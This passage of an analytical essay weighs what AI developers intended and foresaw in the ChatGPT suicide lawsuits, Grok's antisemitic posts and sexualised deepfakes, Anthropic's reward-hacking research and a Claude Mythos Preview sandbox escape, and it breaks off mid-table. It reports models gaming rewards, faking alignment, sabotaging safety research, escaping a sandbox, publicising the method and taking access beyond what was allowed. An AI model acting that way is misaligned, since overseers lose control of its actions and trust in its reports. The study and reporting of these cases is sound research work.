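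It is less clear what OpenAI knew. The Raines infer from the system card that it had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts, and they accuse it of concealing the danger. But if it had tested only single prompts, it may not have known how bad the problem was. The Raines allow for this in their complaint, alleging that OpenAI learned of the weakness either in its hurried testing or in the months after the launch. If it learned during testing and released GPT-4o anyway, it accepted the risk from the beginning. If it learned later, it matters a lot whether that was before April 2025. The Raines allege that internal data had by then shown a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises, but they allege this "on information and belief", meaning that they have reason to think it true but no direct knowledge.

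### The coordinated cases and a new kind of evidence

No public ruling has resolved these questions. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California combined the Raines' suit with eleven others for joint management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). He also paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to the joint proceeding. The pause blocked new motions over the exchange of evidence, though the parties still had to discuss existing disputes about it in good faith. The pause was a setback for the Raines, who most need OpenAI's internal documents to make their argument.

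OpenAI has also failed to stop a separate suit over a murder and suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but letting a suit continue does not prove its allegations. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The Raines' allegations about intention therefore appear not to have been tested at trial.

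The other suits add less evidence of design than one might expect from their number. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. More cases of harm can help show that OpenAI had notice of a pattern, if it knew of them at the time. But the petition to combine the cases describes the features that allegedly fostered dependency in the same words as the Raines' amended complaint, beginning with the memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", so the repeated description is not independent evidence.

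IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports on a suit filed in October 2026 about Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who died that February. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from epilepsy medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, noted that it had since discontinued the model, and had not yet answered in court. The family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec set a firm limit on reproducing copyrighted text but gave its guidance on medical advice lower authority. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to write a firm limit and chose not to write one for medical advice.

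This comparison avoids one weakness of the Raines' argument, because it doesn't depend on how an older rule is read or when a new one took effect. In the February 2025 *Model Spec*, the guidance on medical advice does have only "developer" authority. A business building on the model could override it, but an ordinary user could not, contrary to what the article suggests. OpenAI may have changed this by the time Wan was using ChatGPT. It also had a plausible reason to let businesses override the guidance, since a hospital might need a model that gives definite advice. The ranking is decent evidence that OpenAI weighed the two subjects differently. It is less useful for the Raines, because OpenAI gave its ban on encouraging self-harm the same rank as its limit on copyrighted text, and GPT-4o allegedly broke the ban anyway.

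### The Raine case on the five questions

OpenAI intended ChatGPT to keep talking with people in distress, and it published that intention. The claim that it also intended users to become dependent is an allegation that no public document proves. Nobody outside the company knows what training rewarded in conversations about suicide. OpenAI had certainly foreseen that suicidal people would ask ChatGPT for help and for suicide methods, but the public evidence does not show when it learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. It acknowledged this weakness in August 2025 and then added parental controls and improved newer models, but it kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT until February 2026. On this evidence, the harm was a foreseeable result of instructing ChatGPT to stay in these conversations with safeguards that OpenAI had not tested well enough. From August 2025 at the latest,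 OpenAI knew about the remaining risk and accepted it.

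## Grok's offensive posts and sexualised images

A system prompt reaches the model directly, unlike OpenAI's Model Spec, so it is better evidence of what a developer asked its model to do. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published the system prompts of its chatbot Grok since 2025. On 8 July that year, Grok's account on Musk's social network X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Around the new year, X users got the same account to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. xAI blamed the posts on old instructions restored by accident, and the images on users who broke its rules.

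### The instructions of July 2025

xAI began publishing its prompts after an earlier embarrassment. In May 2025 an employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated such views in public, as The Decoder reports. Grok also expressed scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. xAI blamed unauthorised changes to the prompt and, according to Business Today (2025), started posting the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

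Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". PolitiFact reports that he promised an overhaul and announced on 4 July that Grok had improved significantly, and that new lines appeared in the public prompt over the holiday weekend. The programmer Lucas Hansen, quoted by Fortune (2025), dated the change to Monday 7 July. A second change followed late that night. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to separate code had unexpectedly brought back "deprecated" instructions, which xAI had stopped using.

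| Instruction | When it applied | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" | Added between 4 and 7 July | Public prompt |
| Do not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, if they are substantiated | Added between 4 and 7 July, withdrawn after the posts, allowed again on 15 July | Public prompt |
| Be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | For 16 hours from about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July | xAI's statement |
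| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." | The same 16 hours | xAI's statement |
| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" | The same 16 hours | xAI's statement |

xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and paused Grok's replies later that day. Its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), said that it was removing them and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and named the last three lines in the table as the cause. Its engineers had found them through "ablations", which means taking out parts of the instructions to see what changes. In the passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI says the lines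 made Grok ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging, and made it reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The company also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, according to the copy of its statement on *groks instructies*, a personal web page.

Outsiders could read the public prompt and see when it changed. But they couldn't inspect the old code or repeat the ablations on the system as it ran that night, so they had to rely on xAI's account for the last three rows of the table. The posts' timestamps allow a partial check. If xAI is right, the worst posts should fall within the 16 hours, and any similar posts from before 11 pm would need another explanation.

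The obvious rival explanation for the posts is the public instruction that allowed politically incorrect claims. xAI withdrew it after the posts but allowed such answers again on 15 July. This fits xAI's account, because if xAI had traced the posts to other instructions, it had less reason to leave this one out. It also shows that xAI wanted a chatbot that would say politically incorrect things. Restoring something after losing it is one of Bratman's marks of intention, and xAI restored this permission a week after a scandal over Grok's hate speech. The old instruction about offending people expresses much the same wish, so xAI can be right that Grok was running on the wrong instructions that night even though xAI still held the attitude behind one of them.

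### Why a short instruction has wide effects

Whoever wrote the line about tone probably pictured Grok answering a joke with a joke. But the line applied without exception in every thread where someone called on Grok, so reflecting the tone of a thread of antisemitic posts meant writing another antisemitic post. The instruction to be engaging also encouraged such replies, and the line about giving offence weakened an obvious reason to hold back.

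A restaurant manager might tell new waiters to match the mood of each table. She wants them to be cheerful with a birthday party, and it doesn't occur to her to add that they shouldn't join in with a table's racist jokes. She relies on their judgement for that. xAI seems to have relied on Grok's training in the same way, but on 8 July the explicit instructions overrode that training.

The person writing a prompt also can't assume that users will keep to the situations she had in mind. Suppose Grok writes a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is in a hateful thread (both figures are invented). That is 100 replies a day. If people discover that Grok will join in and start calling it into such threads, the share may rise to one in 100, or 10,000 replies a day. Musk's remark about compliance describes something like this. He has a fair point about who provoked the posts, but a public chatbot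 on X was always going to have such users.

Some of the behaviour did not come from an instruction. On 15 July, in a statement that Willison also reproduces, xAI described two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model, which has none, searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked what it thought about a topic, it looked for what xAI or Musk had said about it. The Decoder points out that Grok 4's prompt did not tell it to consult Musk's opinions. Anyone who inferred xAI's wishes from this behaviour alone would have wrongly concluded that xAI had given such an instruction.

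Someone who writes an instruction intends its wider effects only if they would count those effects as the instruction working. xAI would presumably have counted a rude joke about journalists as success, but it treated the praise of Hitler as a failure and switched off Grok's replies within a day. This is good evidence that xAI did not want those posts, but not that they were unforeseeable. Two months earlier, a single added warning had appeared in Grok's public posts, and xAI knew that some threads on X contain hate speech. A careful developer would have tested the tone instruction on such threads before first using it. xAI's best reply is that nobody chose to use the instruction on 7 July, in which case xAI was careless in checking the update rather than in writing the prompt.

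### What the image tool was for

xAI launched Grok Imagine, a tool for making images and video, in July 2025. It marketed a "spicy mode", which Virginia's attorney general alleges was "built to produce nudity". A proposed class action in California alleges that the mode almost always showed women naked from the waist up, even when the user had not asked for nudity, according to Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*. The name alone suggests that xAI wanted to attract people with sexual content. That is different from wanting sexual images of people who had not agreed to them.

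In late December 2025, X began letting users edit images on the site, including other people's, as Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place* explains. The feature did not require the consent of the person pictured, so users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. According to a later lawsuit summarised in NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Using Child Survivor Photos*, the surge of sexualised images began after Musk asked Grok to show him in a bikini.

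The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Over half showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* notes that this is an estimate, not a count of illegal images. The estimate is equivalent to over 11,000 images an hour, while Canada's privacy commissioner spoke of more than 6,000 an hour at one point. The Center and the commissioner may have defined "sexualised" differently. On either figure, making these images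 was one of the main uses of the tool, and too common for xAI to have missed.

### When xAI knew and what it changed

xAI knew about the problem almost from the start of January. X's safety account posted a warning then that "Anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. The writer Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges in a lawsuit that she reported images of herself, some with her hijab removed, on about 2 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says the company hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. The British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

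xAI's first limit, according to the lawsuit that NDTV describes, was to reserve image generation for paying subscribers. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had measures to stop Grok's account from creating intimate images of people. xAI also said that it had blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". In early February, Reuters journalists could still get sexualised images from Grok after telling it that the subjects did not consent, NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* reports.

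At the average rate estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Grok would have posted about 800,000 more sexualised images in the three days after Ofcom made contact. The rate surely varied, so the real number may have been much lower, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how many images even a few days' delay could add.

### What continued availability shows

Leaving a feature running after a warning doesn't prove that a company wants the harm. Nearly any photo-editing tool can produce indecent images, and few people would expect its maker to withdraw it after the first complaint. xAI argues that people who made such images deliberately broke its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it quickly strengthened those safeguards. It says it now automatically screens every prompt and finished image, and reports offenders to the police where warranted. The company has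 also sued at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

Mondaq's account gives this some support, since it also describes users writing prompts designed to get round Grok's safeguards. But the explanation doesn't cover the whole episode. xAI didn't block edits that put real people in revealing clothing until mid-January, which implies that users had needed no workaround for those before. The phrase "where it's illegal" also makes the law the test, so xAI seems to have been prepared to allow some of these images wherever they were lawful. A company that objected to the images in themselves would have made consent the test and applied it everywhere.

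In July, xAI switched off Grok's replies on the day it noticed the antisemitic posts, which shows that it could act quickly when it wanted something to stop. In January it could presumably have switched off the editing of photographs while it built better filters, but it kept the feature and restricted it in stages. By then it had more users to lose. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the number of people using Grok had risen sharply in December. Fear of losing customers is an ordinary business reason for not suspending a product, and a company that continues for that reason, knowing of the harm, has accepted the harm in order to keep its customers.

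The evidence that xAI accepted the risk became stronger in June 2026. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended that the company suspend Grok Imagine until it could show that its safeguards worked, and xAI refused, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. By then it had had five months to learn what the tool could do. But xAI was also working to reduce the risk: it agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits, and had begun searching for sexual deepfakes before anyone reported them. Dufresne said he was encouraged by the changes, Anews' *Groks AI image generation tool violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports.

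### What regulators and courts had found by December 2026

Dufresne's finding is the firmest so far. He concluded that xAI and X had broken Canadian privacy law by launching the tool without adequate safeguards and using people's personal information without valid consent, though he has no power to fine them or order changes. xAI disagreed, saying it had taken all reasonable steps. The finding also bears on xAI's efforts to foresee the tool's privacy risks. The company did not finish assessing them until March 2026, eight months after the launch, and even then the assessment did not reflect them accurately, according to Mondaq's *What The OPC's Grok Decision Means For Your Organization*.

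Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties over illegal content and had reached no finding against X when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) in October. It could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in British law, but it says xAI also restricted the app after talking with Ofcom.

The European Commission was also still investigating at the start of December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports alone don't show whether X had failed to consider Grok's risks or preferred not to discuss them. Vergnolle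 concludes that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Removing safeguards would be much stronger evidence of intention than never building them, because removal takes a decision and a failure to build them could be neglect.

In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images, alleging that safeguards had been removed. They sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to build Grok's growth on sexual content, that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards", and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". If records show that someone removed working filters to attract users, then xAI intended the filters to be weak, as a means to growth. Even then, it would be unclear whether xAI intended Grok to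 produce images of unwilling people or only intended looser rules that made them easy to produce. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, so evidence may exist.

No court had ruled on these claims by early December. Konnath (2026) reports in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* that a federal judge in California refused in September to pause the proposed class action or move it to Texas. That decision settled only where and when the case would proceed. In Britain the company is defending a claim by the MP Jess Asato, arguing that obviously fictitious images can't breach anyone's privacy. It could make this legal argument whatever it had intended.

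### The two episodes on the five questions

In July 2025, xAI wanted Grok to distrust the media and be willing to give offence. No public evidence shows that it wanted antisemitic posts. xAI traced the fault to Grok's instructions, so what training rewarded matters less here. The company had known since May that a small change to the prompt could affect Grok's public posts. The faulty update ran for 16 hours before xAI switched off the replies, apologised and named the lines it held responsible. The posts were a foreseeable effect of a tone that xAI had at some point asked for, and they reached the public through a careless update.

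xAI intended its image tool to be permissive and advertised its sexual content. The claim that it removed safeguards to grow is an allegation, and little is public about what the model was rewarded for in training. xAI launched the tool before it had finished assessing the privacy risks, but it knew of the abuse by the first days of January. It kept the tool running, added limits in stages and later refused to suspend it. Whatever xAI expected in December, from January it accepted the sexualised images as a side effect, though it made increasing efforts to limit them.

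## Anthropic's experiments on models that learned to cheat

Little is publicly known about what training rewarded in Grok's image tool or in ChatGPT's conversations about suicide. In an experiment, researchers choose the training data and the reward, so they can compare these with the model's resulting behaviour. Two experiments published in 2025 suggest that a narrow fault in training can lead to wider misconduct that the models were not trained to commit.

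### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code had also made it hostile on subjects unrelated to programming. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and later work on it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They expected the model to learn only to write insecure code. It did so more than 80% of the time, but it also made claims such as that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or malicious, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers called this effect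 "emergent misalignment".

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models did not turn hostile in the standard tests, so the flawed code can't have been the whole cause. They suggest that the difference comes from the intention an answer implies. A helpful programmer might well write a flawed example for a teacher, but only a malicious or very careless one would slip a flaw into a stranger's code.

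Almost no one seems to have predicted this result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by other researchers, says that Betley's group surveyed experts before publishing, and that the experts' responses showed the result was highly unexpected. Betley and colleagues likewise write that it surprised "even researchers in the field". A careful developer could hardly have been expected to predict an effect that specialists did not, but that excuse only applies before February 2025, when the result became public.

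The headline figures may make the effect look larger than it is. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that one open model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers only 4–6% of the time, and argues that the higher rates depend on selected questions or on formats resembling the training data. Betley and colleagues agree that a similar format strengthens the effect, and warn that their tests may not predict harm in practice. The objection is a good reason to distrust any single percentage, but a weaker reason to dismiss the effect, since the original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

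### How Anthropic's model learned to cheat

No company would deliberately train a product on sabotaged code, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning without anyone arranging it, which makes it more worrying. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, which examined whether learning to cheat on programming tasks would have a similar effect to training on sabotaged code.

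The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate the reward and then trained it in real programming environments. Anthropic used these environments in its own production training. In one version of the experiment, the system prompt described the cheats, such as ending a program before any test could fail. In the other, the researchers first trained the model on invented articles and papers that discussed the cheats, and the prompt didn't mention them. In both versions, a successful cheat earned the reward.

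The word "natural" in the title therefore needs some qualification. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) says that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the cheats without such help. The invented documents could also have affected the model's character before any reinforcement learning. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, earlier preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents which merely discuss Claude's tendency to cheat can make it cheat more or less. Anthropic avoided this problem in the November study by using one particular set of documents and diluting them to 1% of the text. The model then behaved no worse than before.

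Once the model had learned to cheat, it misbehaved in ways that its training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged research on AI safety. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests.

A later experiment shows the timing more closely. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, adapted from *ImpossibleBench*, and described some cheats in the prompt. The model's misconduct rose as it began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. In a second version of the experiment, misconduct levelled off when cheating reached that point.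 The training algorithm, like DeepSeek's, compares attempts at the same problem, so when they all cheat and earn the same reward, it has almost nothing left to reinforce. The misconduct therefore seems to come from learning to cheat rather than just from longer training.

### What ordinary safety training repaired

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, based on human judgements of its answers. According to The Decoder, this worked in chat but not in programming tasks. The training worked better when its examples covered a wider range of situations. Yudelson and Ivanov list diverse safety training as one of three remedies that succeeded in Anthropic's study, along with preventing the cheating and changing the training prompts.

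A partial repair can leave a fault that appears only where nobody tests for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried two obvious remedies for the insecure-code effect. First, they took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the system prompt asked it to format its answers like computer code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

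The second remedy, mixing good examples into the original training data, left a much larger problem. With 20% insecure code in the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were with the code-like format. Something similar might happen at a real company, where good examples are likely to dilute any bad ones that get into training. A developer that has read these results can't put much weight on clean chat tests if its model will be used for programming.

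### Permission to cheat

One remedy was to tell the model during training that it was allowed to cheat, a technique called "inoculation prompting". A summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog defines it as changing training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour, and reports that it worked in four settings where models were trained on flawed example answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating did not lead to other misconduct in the same way.

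The wording of the instruction affected how much the model cheated. Anthropic found that "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" was highly effective against the wider misconduct, but the model also learned to cheat more often. In a milder instruction, Anthropic called the request unusual and told the model that the task was "just to make the grading script pass". This worked as well against the misconduct. Anthropic recommended this kind of wording to other developers and said it had already begun using the technique to train Claude.

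One explanation is the same as for the teacher who asked for insecure code. A locksmith who opens a door at the owner's request is doing his job, but he would be a burglar if he made the same movements in secret. Similarly, a model that cheats when cheating is forbidden or unmentioned is being trained to act like someone who deceives an employer, while a model that cheats with the prompt's permission is being trained to follow an unusual instruction.

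*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a less psychological explanation, that the model learns to associate the bad behaviour with the added prompt and behaves well in normal use because that prompt is absent. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small models. They cheated nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt included an extra line pointing towards the loophole, and almost stopped when the researchers removed it. But this experiment measured cheating, not wider misconduct, so it can't rule out the first explanation for Anthropic's result.

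Whichever explanation is right, a company that uses inoculation prompting accepts some cheating in training to avoid a worse fault. An investigator who found an instruction to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" in its files could easily misread it as proof that the company wanted a model that cheats. The company would gladly give up the cheating if it could keep everything else, so it passes Sargeant's test. But it can't claim that the cheating surprised it, since it wrote the permission because it expected some.

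### What the permission leaves behind

Inoculated models may still have learned the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt very rarely misbehaved by default, but that it was fairly easy to make them misbehave, for example with the system prompt "You are evil".

Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could also trigger misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then tested it with prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The inoculated model gave misaligned answers, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 did not. It gave them especially often under a prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post. This is nearly the wording that xAI blamed for Grok's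 antisemitic posts in July 2025. The experiment shows that the same line can be harmless in one model and trigger misconduct in another, so removing lines from a prompt, as xAI's engineers did, can't establish that the underlying model played no part. The experiment is not evidence that xAI trained Grok on anything similar.

These experiments mostly trained models on example answers they hadn't written, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When later given the exact training prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also stopped similar and even opposite prompts from having any effect. Anthropic's method is therefore probably safer than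 the worst of these results suggest, although other models benefited less from being trained on their own answers.

Inoculation also doesn't reliably reduce the cheating itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation on programming tasks still cheated between 23% and 45% of the time, depending on the system prompt used in the test, and results varied widely between runs. A model trained without any remedy cheated 49.8% of the time under its training prompt.

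### Replications and failures in 2026

Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating Anthropic's result.

| Experiment | Models | How they learned of the cheats | Wider misconduct | Effect of permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | A pretrained model of its own | Prompts or invented documents | Strong and consistent | Largely stopped the spread |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompts or invented documents | Inconsistent | No measurable benefit |
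| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompts | Clear increase | Close to models that never cheated |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Mostly by trial and error | Almost none | Not the focus; forbidding cheating made no difference |

The AI Security Institute's models reliably learned to cheat, but their overall misconduct scores reached only about 4–12% at their highest and varied a lot from run to run. The institute's researchers saw no benefit from inoculation, perhaps because there was little misconduct to prevent.

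Yudelson and Ivanov's result is the most serious challenge to Anthropic's finding. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, on a wide variety of programming tasks without teaching them the cheats beforehand. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. It even replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. But after training, both models showed almost no misconduct on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training too. According to The Decoder's headline, strict prohibitions had made Anthropic's model more likely to sabotage and lie. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke such misconduct by telling their models that cheating was evil and must never happen. The models soon went back to cheating, but their behaviour did not otherwise get worse.

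Both open models do become misaligned when researchers fine-tune them on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that varied tasks taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a general character, while Anthropic's documents may have led its model to associate reward hacking, as a single trait, with malice. Alternatively, Yudelson and Ivanov's training may have been too weak to produce the effect. One commenter on their post says that several private attempts to produce it failed and went unpublished, and another says that no malicious persona appeared in OpenAI's training either. If unsuccessful attempts usually stay private, the published work makes the effect look more common than it is.

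Jose and Stastny also tested whether developers could give the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed to break an existing association between cheating and malice, and may have strengthened it. They used one model and relatively little text, and they note that Anthropic's constitution, which also discusses inoculation prompting, may work better because companies train on such documents at a larger scale. Still, a developer that checks only what a model says about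 cheating could misjudge how training will change its behaviour.

### What published research makes foreseeable

If a model trained in 2023 learned to cheat and was later caught deceiving its operators, its developer could fairly have called the connection unforeseeable. Warnings have accumulated since then. In 2024, Anthropic published research on how gaming a reward could, in principle, develop into more worrying behaviour. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way could make it misbehave more broadly. That August, Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* reported that some models became misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of cheating. Anthropic's November study produced the effect in the company's own training environments. By April 2026, a survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), was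 describing a progression from local shortcuts to broader misconduct "in some cases".

Those last words limit what a developer should have expected. The research is enough to warn developers that cheating can spread, and it gives some idea of what the wider misconduct might look like. It isn't enough to predict that any particular model will turn malicious, and after Yudelson and Ivanov's result a developer could reasonably think its own model would not. But when results about a serious fault conflict, it is sensible to test for the fault, and several groups have made their tests public.

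Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, published research can increase a developer's degree of blame in two ways: by showing that a risk is higher than the developer thought, and by offering a less costly remedy. The figures here are invented, with N set at 10. Before the research, a careful developer might have put the chance of cheating spreading at 1%. The only remedy it knew, rebuilding its training tasks to make cheating impossible, would have cost 6. Its degree of blame for going ahead would be 0.01 × (10 − 6)/10 = 0.004. If the research raises the chance to 30%, the degree of blame rises to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If someone then publishes a remedy that costs 0.1 and reduces the chance from 30% to 10%, such as a sentence in the training prompt, the degree of blame for not using it is 0.2 × (10 − 0.1)/10, or about 0.2. This is higher even though the new remedy is less complete than the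 old one, because the developer had so little reason not to use it.

The research is weaker evidence of what a company wanted. A company that ignores a published warning may be careless, or it may have read the warning and accepted the risk, and we would need its internal messages to tell which. There is less doubt about what Anthropic knew than about what its competitors knew, because Anthropic ran the experiment. If cheating spreads in one of its later models, Anthropic can't say it didn't know this was possible, though it can still say it didn't know it would happen.

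### The experiments on the five questions

Anthropic intended its models to cheat so that it could find out what would follow, and its reward favoured cheating. The reward did not favour the wider misconduct, which the researchers were looking for but did not want in a product. They already knew from Betley and colleagues that a narrow fault could spread to other behaviour, but not that reward hacking in their own environments would have this effect. Anthropic kept using reinforcement learning to train Claude and added inoculation prompts, so it accepted that some cheating would continue. It published the result and recommended a remedy. Since November 2025 at the latest, Anthropic and any developer that reads its competitors' research have been able to foresee that reward hacking might lead to wider misconduct.

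## Claude Mythos Preview and the escape it was asked to make

Anthropic encouraged models to cheat in order to study cheating, and its testers did something similar with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability Anthropic says it did not explicitly train. They gave the model a secured sandbox, and a simulated user, played by another AI model, told it to try to escape and message the researcher in charge. It did both. Anthropic called this a "requested sandbox escape" in the model's system card of April 2026, but several later accounts left out the request.

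### What the simulated user asked for

The model found a way to get broad internet access from a system that Anthropic had limited to a few approved services. It then emailed the researcher, who wasn't expecting to hear from it. It also posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites. Anthropic described the posts as a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

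The internet access is harder to classify. Anthropic lists it among the "additional, more concerning actions" that followed the escape, but the model could hardly have sent an email without reaching some outside service. It may have gained more access than it needed to send the message.

Suppose a bank hires a burglar to test its vault. It wants him to try so that it can learn whether he can get in, though it would presumably prefer that he fail. He gets in, phones the manager as agreed, and then pins a description of his method to a noticeboard in a quiet street. The bank has good reason to object to the notice, but not to the break-in, which it asked for.

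The escape was also more limited than it sounds. The model's weights were on a separate system, and in this test it showed no ability to reach them or any of Anthropic's internal services. Outside testers found that an early version was very good at getting out of sandboxes with known weaknesses, but when tested on a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, it found no new way out.

### The same method in training

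The model tried to escape in this test because it was asked to, but it had also used the same technique unasked during training. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records from the model's reinforcement learning and found that it had occasionally got round network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut in its task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

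Anthropic classed these episodes as reward hacking and said the model had used the access only to complete its tasks. The review also flagged a broader habit of gaining more access than a task allowed, in about 0.2% of episodes. Telling the model not to do this did not always stop it. These episodes are better evidence about the model's tendencies than the famous email, because they show what it did when something blocked it from getting a higher score.

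### Ignored limits and hidden tracks

The system card also describes misconduct by the model during ordinary work at Anthropic. Most of the rates it reports come from automated monitoring of internal use, including in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

| Conduct | Versions | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round restrictions to complete a user's task | Earlier versions and, to a lesser extent, the final one | Under 0.01% of completions |
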